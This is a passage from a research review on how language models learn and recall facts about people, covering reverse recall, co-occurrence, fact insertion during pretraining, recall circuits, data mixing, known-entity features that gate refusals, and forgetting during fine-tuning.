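Newer models still do worse on reverse questions, but not when they only have to pick the answer from a list. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually gets it right when given the Wikipedia text that precedes it. They count a fact as known if, without that text, the model usually answers each of four questions correctly, two in the original direction and two reversed.

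By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33 per cent. When models were allowed to reason first, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. Frontier models had encoded obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but recall of the two often differed by more than 25 points.

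Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how the two are defined. A fact counts as encoded if it passes one of two tests, but it counts as known only if it passes all four. If 8 per cent of facts failed each of the four tests, independently of the others, about 28 per cent would fail at least one (author's arithmetic). Real failures surely overlap, so the definitions don't explain the whole gap, but they make the raw percentages hard to compare.

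A fact can also count as "encoded" without being stored at the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li's models with one fixed biography per person would pass the encoding test but fail the questions. Probes of these models showed that they had stored the employer's name but tied it to the preceding text instead of the person. A frontier model that completes a Wikipedia passage may have stored the passage in the same way. Calderon and colleagues designed their method for models whose weights they couldn't examine, so it can't distinguish a fact that is stored at the name but hard to reach from one that was never stored there.

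The multiple-choice result is similarly ambiguous. Calderon and colleagues take it as evidence that models fail reverse questions because of poor recall rather than missing knowledge. But a model could answer "Who is Ada Quill Brandt's daughter?" from a list by retrieving each option's mother and choosing Nora when it finds Ada. This would require only the forward association, from Nora to Ada. Probes or interventions at the position of each option could test whether models do this.

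### Which comes first, recognising or producing?

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts and tested them after every pass through the data. The models came from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training sentences only stated the facts. In the tests, the models had to supply the answer, accept a correct statement and reject a false one. In all four families, models learned to judge statements before they could produce the answers. This gap usually closed with more training, but the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end.

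The size of the gap varied between models and over training, but a test on GPT 5.4 gives some idea of its scale. On basketball games from around 2013, the model gave the right final score 50 per cent of the time, accepted correct scores 80 per cent of the time and rejected false ones 88 per cent of the time. Its average accuracy at judging scores was therefore 84 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the model either knew the score or guessed, 84 per cent would correspond to knowing 68 per cent of the scores (author's arithmetic), which would narrow the gap from 34 points to 18.

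Judging a statement can take less information than producing the answer, which could explain the remaining gap without separate storage for the two. A model that has learned only that Nora was born in South America can reject Oslo and will probably accept Lima, but it can't name the city. It would also accept Bogotá, so the result depends heavily on which false statements the test uses. Davidson and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models on a changed answer to a fact. The models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

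Elhelo and colleagues found nearly the opposite order when they followed a model through its original training. They tested 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B on facts in six formats. They counted a format as available at the first checkpoint where the model reliably retrieved at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

| Format | Available from |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 steps |
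| Filling in a blank | 70,000 steps |
| Open question | 85,000 steps |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 steps |
| Choosing the wrong answer | 868,000 steps |
| True or false | the later long-context stage |

The two studies probably measure different things. Davidson and colleagues started with models that already knew how to judge a statement, so they measured how quickly a new fact became usable in a familiar format. Their models also reasoned before answering. OLMo had to learn the formats as well as the facts, and ordinary text gives a model far more practice at continuing sentences than at labelling them true or false. Which ability comes first therefore depends on whether the model already knows the format, and a late correct answer to a true-or-false question is weak evidence of when the model learned the fact.

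### The same fact in different formats

Elhelo and colleagues tried to allow for this by asking when a fact should appear in a format if all formats drew on one shared store. Their prediction is

E(fact, format) ≤ max( E(fact, any other format), E(format) )

where E is the first checkpoint at which something is available. Suppose that the model can fill in the blank in "Nora plays the ___" at step 200,000, and that open questions became available at step 85,000. With a shared store, it should be able to answer "Which instrument does Nora play?" by step 200,000. If it can do so only at step 400,000, the prediction fails.

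It failed for 47.9 per cent of 1,031 testable pairs of fact and format, and for 50.3 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Changing the threshold for reliable retrieval made little difference in the smaller model, but the strictest threshold lowered the larger model's figure to 33.5 per cent. Facts that first appeared in a format where the model produces the answer carried over to other formats fairly often. Facts that first appeared in either multiple-choice format carried over only 3 to 42 per cent of the time, apart from true-or-false questions.

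These figures describe facts in general more than facts about people. The 230 facts cover five relations, with 46 facts each: countries' capitals, countries' official languages, the countries where landmarks are, the cities where companies are headquartered, and the instruments musicians play. Only the last concerns people, and the headline result doesn't separate it from the others.

Some of the failures could also occur if the model used one store of facts for every format. A format counts as available once the model gets a quarter of the facts right in it, so the model may still be improving at that format. Weakly stored facts would then appear later in a difficult format than in an easy one. The model can also answer multiple-choice questions by elimination, before it has learned the fact well enough to produce it in any other format.

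The behavioural result is therefore strong evidence against a store that every format can read equally well as soon as it becomes available. It is weaker evidence that each format has its own store. The masking experiment supports that stronger claim, but neither kind of evidence rules out a small common core that formats access through different routes.

### Right answers without the fact

A model can also pass the usual test without having learned the fact. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on facts about invented countries, cities and animals, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." They compared the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". A model that had learned the fact should give it a much lower probability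 after "not".

The models gave Copperton almost the same probability in both cases, with a log ratio of at most 0.003. They gave it a much higher probability than other cities, so they had learned which words go together, but the word that reversed the meaning had almost no effect.

Other models were trained on text that conveyed the same facts indirectly. A passage might list three cities with a colour for each and then give the colour of Andoria's capital. The right city appears no more often with "Andoria" than the wrong ones do, so the model has to use the colours to identify the capital. These models did distinguish the two sentences, with log ratios of 1.6 to 3.4. The table shows how the two versions of Llama 3 8B scored on questions.

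| Test | Trained on direct statements | Trained on indirect text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reverse question | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning with an unstated fact | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two facts combined | 38.8% | 92.5% |

An internal test could distinguish the two models where the simple question can't. Zhang, Li and Wu reset the fine-tuned weights to their earlier values, one layer after another, and recorded when accuracy fell. After training on direct statements, accuracy on simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. After training on indirect text, both depended on the lowest third.

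They conclude that co-occurrence and true factual association occupy different layers. The intervention shows that the two kinds of training change different parts of the network, but describing the difference as co-occurrence versus true factual association is an interpretation. The models trained on direct statements had seen only positive sentences during fine-tuning, with ten templates per fact, and may have learned to produce the city after any sentence resembling those. The score of 52.5 per cent on reverse questions is also much better than Berglund and colleagues' results, and the reason isn't clear.

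The biography experiments are open to the same doubt. Their sentences are direct, positive statements, and attribute loss measures how well a model completes more of them. Low attribute loss does rule out the simplest kind of co-occurrence, because a model that ignored the attribute type could not tell Nora's birthplace from her current location. But a model could link the name, the attribute type and the city without being able to use the fact in any other way. Adding "not" to the test sentences would not settle this, because a model trained only on these biographies has never learned what negation does. The experimenters would have to include negated sentences about other people in the training text, and then test the model on negated sentences about Nora.

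### Combining the two kinds of evidence

| Question | What behaviour contributes | What internals contribute | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it stored? | A right answer in new wording, if the model couldn't have guessed or inferred it | Probes can show whether the attribute is readable at the name or only after other text | A recited passage can look like a fact about a person. A failed answer or a failed linear probe doesn't prove that nothing is there |
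| Is it retrievable? | The most direct evidence, but only for the format and direction tested | Probes on the name alone tracked success after fine-tuning in Allen-Zhu and Li's models | Multiple choice may need less information than producing the answer. A probe can read something that the model can't put into words |
| Does the model use it? | Reasoning questions and negation show whether the fact affects other answers | Ablation and patching show which components an answer depends on | Co-occurrence is enough for simple questions. A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it |
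| When was it learned? | The first checkpoint that passes a test; loss shows gradual gains that accuracy hides | Attention patterns can reveal a recall circuit forming while the loss is flat | The model may learn the question format later than the fact. Attention to a name doesn't show which facts the model has stored |

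## Does the same sequence appear when large models are trained on real text?

In the biography experiments, every sentence is about someone like Nora Idris Whitfield. A large model trains on trillions of tokens of mixed text, where most people are mentioned rarely, with a lot of unrelated text between mentions. Researchers have studied learning under these conditions by inserting invented facts into that text, examining checkpoints of a large model, and mixing biographies with web pages. Most of this work is about facts in general rather than facts about people, and most of it begins too late in training to show an early plateau.

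### Inserting invented facts into a model's training

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars led by a prime minister called Zorgon. They resumed the original training of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints at roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, adding the passages to certain batches. Forty passages appeared once. Another forty appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart, and the last forty appeared ten times in different wordings.

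After every step, the researchers measured the log-probability of short target phrases in sentences copied from the passages, in paraphrases, and in sentences that combined information from several parts of a passage. In all three, the log-probability jumped each time the model saw the passage, then fell until the next time. The jump was largest for copied sentences and smallest for combined ones. Repeating a passage word for word produced bigger jumps than rewording it, but the gains also faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two methods had produced about the same improvement. Rewording nearly eliminated the difference between copied sentences and paraphrases, which is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's findings on varied biographies.

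If R(t) is the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak, the losses follow

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

In the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, a, the approximate share of the gain lost with each tenfold increase in elapsed time, was 0.25 for paraphrases when the training text was identical each time and 0.23 when it varied. Chang and colleagues think removing duplicates from training data helps partly because models forget reworded text more slowly. But the difference is small, and at the latest checkpoint it disappears for paraphrases and reverses for combined sentences.

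They also infer a "learnability threshold". If the gain from one encounter fades completely before the next, the model will never learn the fact, however long it trains. Extending the fitted line for reworded text to zero puts this threshold at about 87 billion tokens, or 21,000 steps, between encounters. At that rate, a fact would need about 31 evenly spaced encounters in 2.7 trillion tokens (author's arithmetic). But they followed the decay for only about 1,500 steps, and it could level off before the gain reaches zero. They caution that the real threshold may differ and probably varies with the type of fact.

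The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each encounter than the smaller one, but neither gained more at later checkpoints. In the biography experiments, practice on some people made others easier to learn. If the same happens in OLMo-7B, most of the benefit seems to come within the first 170 billion tokens of training. The smaller model's earliest checkpoint learned much less stably than its later ones, and Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need some training before it can acquire facts reliably. They did not study the very beginning of training, when this early stage would occur.

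### What changes inside OLMo-7B

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on 160 real facts of ten kinds, using the finished model and 40 snapshots taken every 5,000 steps from step 5,000 (20 billion tokens) to step 200,000 (838 billion). Accuracy on "location-based" facts, such as a country's capital, reached 80 per cent at step 25,000. Accuracy on "name-based" facts, whose answer is a person's name, such as who wrote a book, did not reach that level until step 70,000. The researchers think this is probably because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has more candidates to choose from.

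This doesn't mean that facts about people come later. Only 12 of the 160 facts are about people. Each gives an athlete's sport, and the researchers count them all as location-based. Nora's birthplace would also count as location-based. The comparison also lacks an equivalent of the no-knowledge baseline. There are few professional sports, so a model that knows nothing about an athlete will sometimes guess the right one.

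To find the components behind each prediction, the researchers started from the predicted token and traced its sources back through the network, keeping only connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then classified each attention head by how widely it contributed:

| Attention heads in OLMo-7B | First snapshot | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General, contributing across whole sentences | 94 | 233 |
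| Specific to the answers of one kind of fact | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to the answers of individual facts | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, out of 1,024 | 113 | 423 |

The general heads stayed fairly consistent, while the heads for individual facts changed most. The set of heads for individual facts in the last snapshot, from step 200,000, had an overlap of only 0.2 with the set in the finished model, from about step 652,000 (1 would mean identical sets). Because so many steps separate the two, the low overlap is weak evidence of how fast the roles change.

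Feed-forward layers looked steadier. All 32 contributed to the answers, and most kept a general role. Hakimi and colleagues caution that they used a much higher threshold for these layers, and that a whole layer contains so many neurons that it will tend to look general. A layer could keep the same role while its weights change to store thousands of new facts.

General roles appear before specialised ones, which resembles the order of learning in the biography models. The resemblance is loose because the study did not measure whether attention moved from template words to names.

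### Do recall circuits settle or keep changing?

Two studies of continued training, in which researchers train an existing model further on new text, seem to disagree. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on template sentences about invented people. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much every connection between components contributed to recall, and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then measured how concentrated the circuit was:

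H = −Σ P(e) · log P(e)

P(e) is the share of the total importance that belongs to connection e, so H falls as importance becomes concentrated in a few connections. H fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown began at the seventh pass through the data in GPT-2 Small, the fourth in GPT-2 Medium and the first in the other two models. Ou and colleagues call the first stage formation and the second optimisation.

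They tested this division in GPT-2 Small by taking the set of connections, or circuit, from one checkpoint and measuring how well it recalled facts with the weights of every other checkpoint. No circuit improved until after formation, when all of them did, and those from after the turning point ended up 54 per cent better on average than earlier ones. Like attention patching, this suggests that the route information takes through a model affects recall, and that this route can develop before recall improves. But recall through each checkpoint's own circuit rose throughout, so there was no plateau. There is also little evidence that formation was a separate phase in the two models that reached their turning point on the first pass.

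Ou and colleagues also report that the middle and deeper layers learn to extract answers before the lower layers enrich their representations. Similarly, attention in the biography models becomes useful before they have learned much about individuals. However, the four models Ou and colleagues studied had already learned to process names in their original training.

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) report that circuits kept changing during training. They trained three models on current versions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The loss fell steadily, but recall of the facts rose and fell. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the 100 main articles for 100 passes, recall peaked at 37 to 38 per cent between the third and fifth passes,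 then dropped to 20 to 23 per cent.

This is almost the reverse of the plateau, but the measures differ. Unlike attribute loss, the loss that Mousavi and colleagues tracked covers every word in an article. A model can get better at predicting an article's phrasing without getting better at answering questions about its subject.

In the same Llama model, the circuit for recalling heads of state lost much of its similarity to the original circuit on the first pass and continued to diverge. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that training keeps changing the pathways for recall. Ou and colleagues had found that similarity increased during training, but they compared each circuit with the final one.

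The same process can produce both trends. Suppose a circuit has 100 connections, and each pass permanently replaces ten of the original connections with new ones. Similarity is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Between the second and eighth passes, similarity to the starting circuit falls from 0.67 to 0.11, while similarity to the circuit after ten passes rises from 0.11 to 0.67 (author's arithmetic). To see whether a circuit is settling, researchers would need to compare each checkpoint with the next.

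One result also does not fit well with the idea of overwriting. With the weights from the last few passes, the original set of connections recalled facts better than it had at any earlier point, even though the highest-ranked connections had changed.

| | Hakimi and colleagues | Ou and colleagues | Mousavi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Original training | Continued training | Continued training with LoRA |
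| Facts used to find circuits | 160 real facts, 12 about people | Biographical facts | Countries' heads of state |
| Reference for similarity | Finished model | Final circuit | Starting circuit |
| Main finding | General heads consistent, heads for individual facts not | Similarity rises, then levels off | Similarity falls from the first pass |

The last two studies both continued training an existing model, so training stage can't explain why they disagree. The choice of reference explains much of the disagreement about circuits, but not why recall kept improving in one study and fell back in the other. Template sentences state each fact directly, while a Wikipedia article surrounds it with other material and may contradict what the model learned from an older version. These differences, or the use of LoRA, might be responsible, but neither study varied them separately.

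### Mixing biographies with web text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained Pythia models from scratch on a mixture of invented biographies and web pages. One model, with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. It recalled almost nothing about anyone when biographies made up 10 to 25 per cent of the text, and its accuracy started to climb steadily only above 30 per cent. A larger model had 410 million parameters and trained on biographies of 1.28 million people. Its accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 30 per cent of the text or less, and reached 80 per cent when they made up 40 per cent.

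Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the training data, the small model had still learned almost nothing about the people in them after 512 billion tokens, by which time each person had appeared about 3,000 times. In Zucchet and colleagues' default run, a model of similar size gets past its plateau after about 32 appearances per person.

A lack of space is not the reason. If the lists of cities, employers and so on are as long as Allen-Zhu and Li's, the biographies contain about 15 million bits. At two bits per parameter, a capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in later work, the small model could hold about nine times as much (author's arithmetic). Gu and colleagues argue instead that facts about people compete with everything else the model could learn. In their theory, storing another bit of biography is worthwhile only if

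r · p > (1 − r) · A · α · M^(−α−1)

The left side is the reduction in loss from storing that bit, where r is the share of biographies in the mixture and p is how often one fact comes up within them. The right side is the reduction in loss from using the same capacity to predict web text better, where M is the model's capacity and A and α describe how web loss falls as capacity grows. If storing a fact about Nora isn't worthwhile, neither is storing any equally common fact, so the model learns facts about almost nobody. A slightly larger share of biographies can make all these facts worth storing at once.

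The right side shrinks as models grow, so larger models should learn rarer facts. The minimum frequency should fall in proportion to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 people who appeared with very unequal frequency and found an exponent of 1.152, close to the predicted 1.283. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer (author's arithmetic).

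The theory describes an ideal, sufficiently trained model and doesn't cover how training produces it. Forgetting between encounters is another possible explanation, but in the longest run each person came up about once every 170 million tokens. The decay measured by Chang and colleagues suggests a threshold roughly 500 times longer for a model with 7 billion parameters (author's arithmetic). A model a hundred times smaller may forget faster, but it would have to forget much faster for this to explain the result.

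The sudden jumps in these experiments occur between separate training runs with different mixtures or model sizes, so they aren't evidence of a plateau within a run. When biographies made up more than 40 per cent of the text, the training time needed grew in inverse proportion to their share, much as the plateau in the experiments on biographies alone grows almost linearly with the number of people. Below 40 per cent, training time grew much faster, so results from biographies alone probably understate how long a model takes to learn rare people from mixed text.

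A model can learn more facts when its training data covers fewer people. When Gu and colleagues kept 56.25 per cent of the 1.28 million people, accuracy rose from almost zero to 39.81 per cent because each remaining person appeared more often. When they kept 62.5 per cent, accuracy was still almost zero.

### How often does a real person have to appear?

Gu and colleagues repeated some of these tests with Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people, each in its original form and ten paraphrases. They continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a mixture that was 10 per cent biographies. Including only half of the people quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Keeping everyone but adding short lines with a name, birth date and occupation worked better still. When there were enough of these lines to triple the frequency of each fact, the model learned 20 times as many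 facts. Frequency may not explain the whole effect, because a short line also puts the fact right next to the name.

They also tested finished Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions based on Wikidata. Because it is difficult to count mentions of a fact in web-scale text, they used the monthly page views of the relevant Wikipedia article as a proxy. For each model, they looked for the popularity above which it answered 60 per cent of questions correctly. This threshold was generally lower for larger models, roughly as the theory predicts, though it fell at different rates in different families. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues likewise attribute most of OLMo-7B's improvement in recall during training to how often facts appear in the text.

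The Wikipedia experiment by Mousavi and colleagues covers 50 people and 50 places. Half of each group appear frequently in the training text, and the other half less often. The table shows recall before the extra training, at each model's best checkpoint, and with the right article in the prompt. The first column is calculated from the reported gains.

| Model | Entities | Before | Best checkpoint | With the article |
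|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | frequent | 49% | 56% | 64% |
| | less frequent | 33% | 42% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | frequent | 60% | 63% | 67% |
| | less frequent | 44% | 47% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | frequent | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| | less frequent | 22% | 33% | 58% |

When the article is included in the prompt, the gap between the two groups nearly disappears or reverses. The gap therefore arises because the models had stored less about the less frequent entities, not because the questions about them were much harder.

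In the table, frequent and less frequent entities gain about the same amount from the extra training, although Mousavi and colleagues conclude that it mostly helps with frequent ones. Their conclusion depends partly on counting an entity as learned once recall reaches 60 per cent, and less frequent entities start much further from that threshold. With ten questions per entity, a single changed answer can also move an entity across the threshold, which exaggerates how often models seem to learn an entity and then forget it.

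None of these studies shows how many mentions are enough for a model to learn facts about a person. They also don't cover private individuals. The people in them have Wikipedia articles, and even the less frequent entities in the last experiment each appear in at least 1,000 documents. To find out what a model states about people mentioned only a handful of times, auditors would need to question it directly about details they can verify, and count correct, wrong and declined answers separately.

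### Has anyone observed the plateau in full-scale training?

In the studies discussed here, the plateau in large models is inferred from results in small ones. Chang and colleagues measured individual facts at every training step, but started after the model had already trained on about 170 billion tokens. Hakimi and colleagues started at 20 billion tokens, but reported accuracy for groups of facts. Early Pythia and OLMo checkpoints show repetition and near-parallel internal vectors, but these do not involve recall of facts.

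A smooth average can hide plaateaus for individual facts. Suppose the person ranked i in fame appears once every 10·i steps, and a model knows nothing about anyone until their 20th appearance, when it learns everything at once. It learns the 100th person at step 20,000 and the 200th at step 40,000. The number of people it knows rises linearly, even though its knowledge of the 500th person stays flat until step 100,000. This example is the author's reasoning, not a measurement, and a smooth average is equally compatible with gradual learning of each fact.

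After the researchers excluded cases where log-probability fell, the first encounter with an inserted fact raised it most, and later encounters raised it by a fairly constant amount. This is some evidence for gradual learning, at least in a model that has already trained for a long time, because if each fact had its own plateau in log-probability, the first few encounters should have had little effect. Accuracy could still stay flat for a while as log-probability rises.

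Training a model on text about Zorgon makes his name more probable in any sentence about Martian politics, whether or not the model has linked it to a particular government. Without a no-knowledge baseline for the inserted facts, we can't tell how much of the early rise in probability comes from this effect.

A shared plateau, in which the model can't yet use names to recall facts about anyone, would be easier to find. It should show up in averages near the beginning of training, and it may be short because real text mentions some people much more often than others. OLMo-7B's developers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps from the start, so researchers could look for the plateau before step 5,000. They could compare the probability of a well-known person's birthplace after that person's name with its probability after other people's names. During a plateau, birthplaces would already be more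 probable than other words, but the two probabilities would be similar.

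## What happens with people the model has never seen?

Zucchet and colleagues invented 16,000 people who never appear in the training text and tested the biography model on them throughout training. The weights contain no information about where an unseen person was born, so the best possible loss on these people is the no-knowledge baseline. Shortly after the plateau ends, the loss on people in the training text falls below that baseline, while the loss on unseen people rises above it because the model begins to give confident false answers about them.

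### Why a loss above the baseline means overconfidence

Suppose a stranger called Nora Idris Castell has a birthplace drawn at random from the 800 cities. If the model gives every city the same probability, its loss on her birthplace is 6.68, whichever city is correct. If it instead gives Lima a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over the other cities, the loss is 0.69 when Lima is correct and 7.38 when it isn't. Lima is correct for one stranger in 800, so the average loss is 7.37. With 99 per cent on Lima, the average would be 11.27 (author's arithmetic).

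For K equally common values, the average loss over many strangers is

average loss = ln K + D

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictions are from the true frequencies. D is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so a model can't gain on strangers by favouring particular cities.

D would also be positive if the model put probability on words that aren't cities, so Zucchet and colleagues measured the probability of the top token and the entropy of the predictions as well. The model was less confident about strangers than about people it had trained on, and this gap changed little when they increased the population. They conclude that one could, to some extent, use confidence to detect false answers. But these are averages over thousands of people, and a difference in averages doesn't guarantee that confidence can separate individual true answers from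 false ones.

The false answers may appear because an associative memory returns something for any key. In the three-neuron memory described earlier, Nora Idris Castell's name would activate only the "Nora" neuron, giving Lima a score of 1 and Oslo a score of 0. Training doesn't discourage this, because every training sentence is about a known person and has a right answer. It is unclear which known people shape the answers about strangers, but one could check whether a stranger's false birthplace tends to match that of a known person with the same first and last name.

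How models treat invented names may also indicate how they treat obscure real ones. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of concepts that don't exist, reports that models behave similarly on these and on rare concepts, though it does not establish this for people in particular.

### Features for known and unknown names

The biography model must always predict some attribute value, whereas a chat model can decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal behind such refusals in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a vector from the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, is active for only some inputs.

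The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they compared how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names. The features that best separated the two groups across all four types of entity were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one was active for "LeBron James" and another for "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist. Misspelling Michael Jordan as "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity feature.

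Then they changed these features in the chat models:

- **Adding the unknown-entity direction:** on 100 questions about unknown entities, the smaller model refused almost every time. It also refused to answer about a well-known basketball player.
- **Adding the known-entity direction:** refusals fell only slightly, but in one example the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss.
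- **Removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights that write to the residual stream:** refusals fell sharply.

The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity direction also reduced attention to the name in the heads that extract attributes, so it seems to interfere with recall as well as with the decision to answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model handled questions about Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin. By default, the model's internal features favoured saying it couldn't answer, but "known-entity" features for familiar names suppressed this default. According to Sify's *AI Hallucinations Are a Lie*, a secondhand account, when the researchers suppressed the refusal pathway and activated the known-entity features for Batkin, Claude confidently made up an answer.

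### Recognising a name without having the fact

A familiarity signal applies to a person's name rather than to each fact about them. Suppose a chat model had learned Nora Idris Whitfield's employer and university but not her birthplace. She would count as a known entity under the definition in "Do I Know This Entity?". If her name switched off the default refusal, the model would guess when asked for her birthplace. The Anthropic researchers found some evidence of this in a real case where Claude wrongly attributed a paper to an author whose name it recognised, apparently without having learned which papers that person wrote.

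Namesake errors in OLMo-3-7B suggest that a model can also recognise part of a name from someone else and retrieve facts about the wrong person. For an actor called Sobel, the model produced associations with a rabbi.

How often a model makes up an answer about an unfamiliar name also varies with the kind of fact requested. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four chat models about invented entities, covering 15 kinds of fact. A kind of fact is linear to the extent that one fixed formula can turn a name's vector into the answer. The more linear the kind of fact, the more often the models made up an answer instead of refusing, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

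Lu and colleagues suggest that for some kinds of fact, a linear formula gives an output for any name, including a stranger's, and that other kinds of fact lack this shortcut. They describe the evidence as suggestive rather than direct. The kinds of fact that fit a linear formula may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as how easy it is to guess a plausible answer.

### Do models use the known-entity features?

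Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Such a large change could trigger a refusal through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested the same features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B at values that occur with ordinary names.

They paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied a feature's value from one question to the other. They then calculated

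share reproduced = (refusals with the copied value − refusals without it) / (refusals for unknown entities − refusals for known ones)

Refusals here include any response that expresses uncertainty or rejects the premise. Suppose the model refuses 70 per cent of questions about unknown entities and 10 per cent about known ones. If copying the feature's value raises the refusal rate for known entities to 13 per cent, the feature reproduces 3 of the 60 percentage points, or 5 per cent of the difference.

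Che and Li confirmed that the features separate known from unknown names and that strong steering causes refusals. But copying natural values reproduced only a small fraction of the difference, and refusals increased only when they pushed the unknown-entity feature beyond its natural range. Similarly, when a prompt used a rare alias, copying in the known-entity feature's value from the entity's common name did not restore the accuracy that the common name gives. The tests did detect an effect from a separate direction for refusing instructions, so they aren't simply too weak to find one.

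This doesn't rule out a familiarity signal spread over many features. Che and Li also tested the average difference between the vectors for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding this difference had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, while in Gemma removing it had the stronger effect. They also cite a replication by Vicentino in a Qwen model, where steering a single feature didn't improve calibration but removing several increased false answers.

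A single feature in Gemma therefore detects unfamiliar names well but probably explains little of the model's ordinary refusals. We don't know when such a signal first forms, because all of these tests used finished models. Researchers could test whether a probe at the last token of the name separates known people from strangers at each checkpoint in the biography experiments. That would show whether the signal forms during the plateau or only after the model has stored facts.

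### Teaching the model about strangers

A developer might want to add new people to a finished model by fine-tuning it on their biographies. Zucchet and colleagues tried this with their default model, which had learned facts about 64,000 people. Its recall of those facts collapsed within about a hundred steps, while it learned about the new people much more slowly. The collapse was worse when they added more new people. The loss on the original people rose almost to the no-knowledge baseline, but accuracy stayed above zero, so the model could still retrieve some of the facts.

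They link the slow learning to the confident false answers. Fine-tuning starts from a worse position than the no-knowledge baseline because the model already favours wrong attribute values for the new people. It needs many steps to correct them, and its knowledge of the original people deteriorates in the meantime. The order of events fits this explanation, but a direct test would need a comparison model that makes calibrated predictions about the new people before fine-tuning.

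Replay, which mixes biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, did not prevent the early drop in recall, but it left the model with more of its old knowledge in the end.

Wang and colleagues found the same sudden drop in their biography models and compared replay with regularisation, which adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier training. Regularisation slowed the forgetting but did not change how much the model eventually forgot. With replay, the model kept a substantial amount of old knowledge even when replay made up only 10 per cent of the data. Replaying one old biography for each person led to less forgetting than replaying two for half of the people.

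Their one-layer theory offers a reason. A name token such as "Whitfield" becomes associated with the attribute values it appears with during training. Without replay, those values come only from the new people. A penalty slows the token's shift towards the new values, whereas replay keeps the old values in the training data.

Fine-tuning did far less damage when the people were already in the training data. Zucchet and colleagues took the celebrity model described earlier and fine-tuned it on its 120,000 less common people. Its accuracy on them rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent, with no rapid collapse, so fine-tuning can add facts to a model. The harm seems to depend on whether the model has already begun to learn about the person. However, the less common people made up most of the population, so most of the facts the model could have forgotten were also in the fine-tuning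 data, which may have limited the damage.

### Where the damage occurs

One possible cause is that new names disrupt attention, so the model no longer reads from the right positions even though the facts are still stored. But Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns changed little during fine-tuning. They looked instead to the feed-forward layers, where storing facts about new people could overwrite associations for the old ones.

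To test this idea, they built a network without attention, with one hidden layer of 256 units. It learns to map each random vector, which stands for a name, to one of 30 values. They trained it on 8,192 pairs, then fine-tuned it on new pairs. The old associations collapsed quickly, so the collapse doesn't require attention. Replay and further training on old pairs had effects similar to those in the language model.

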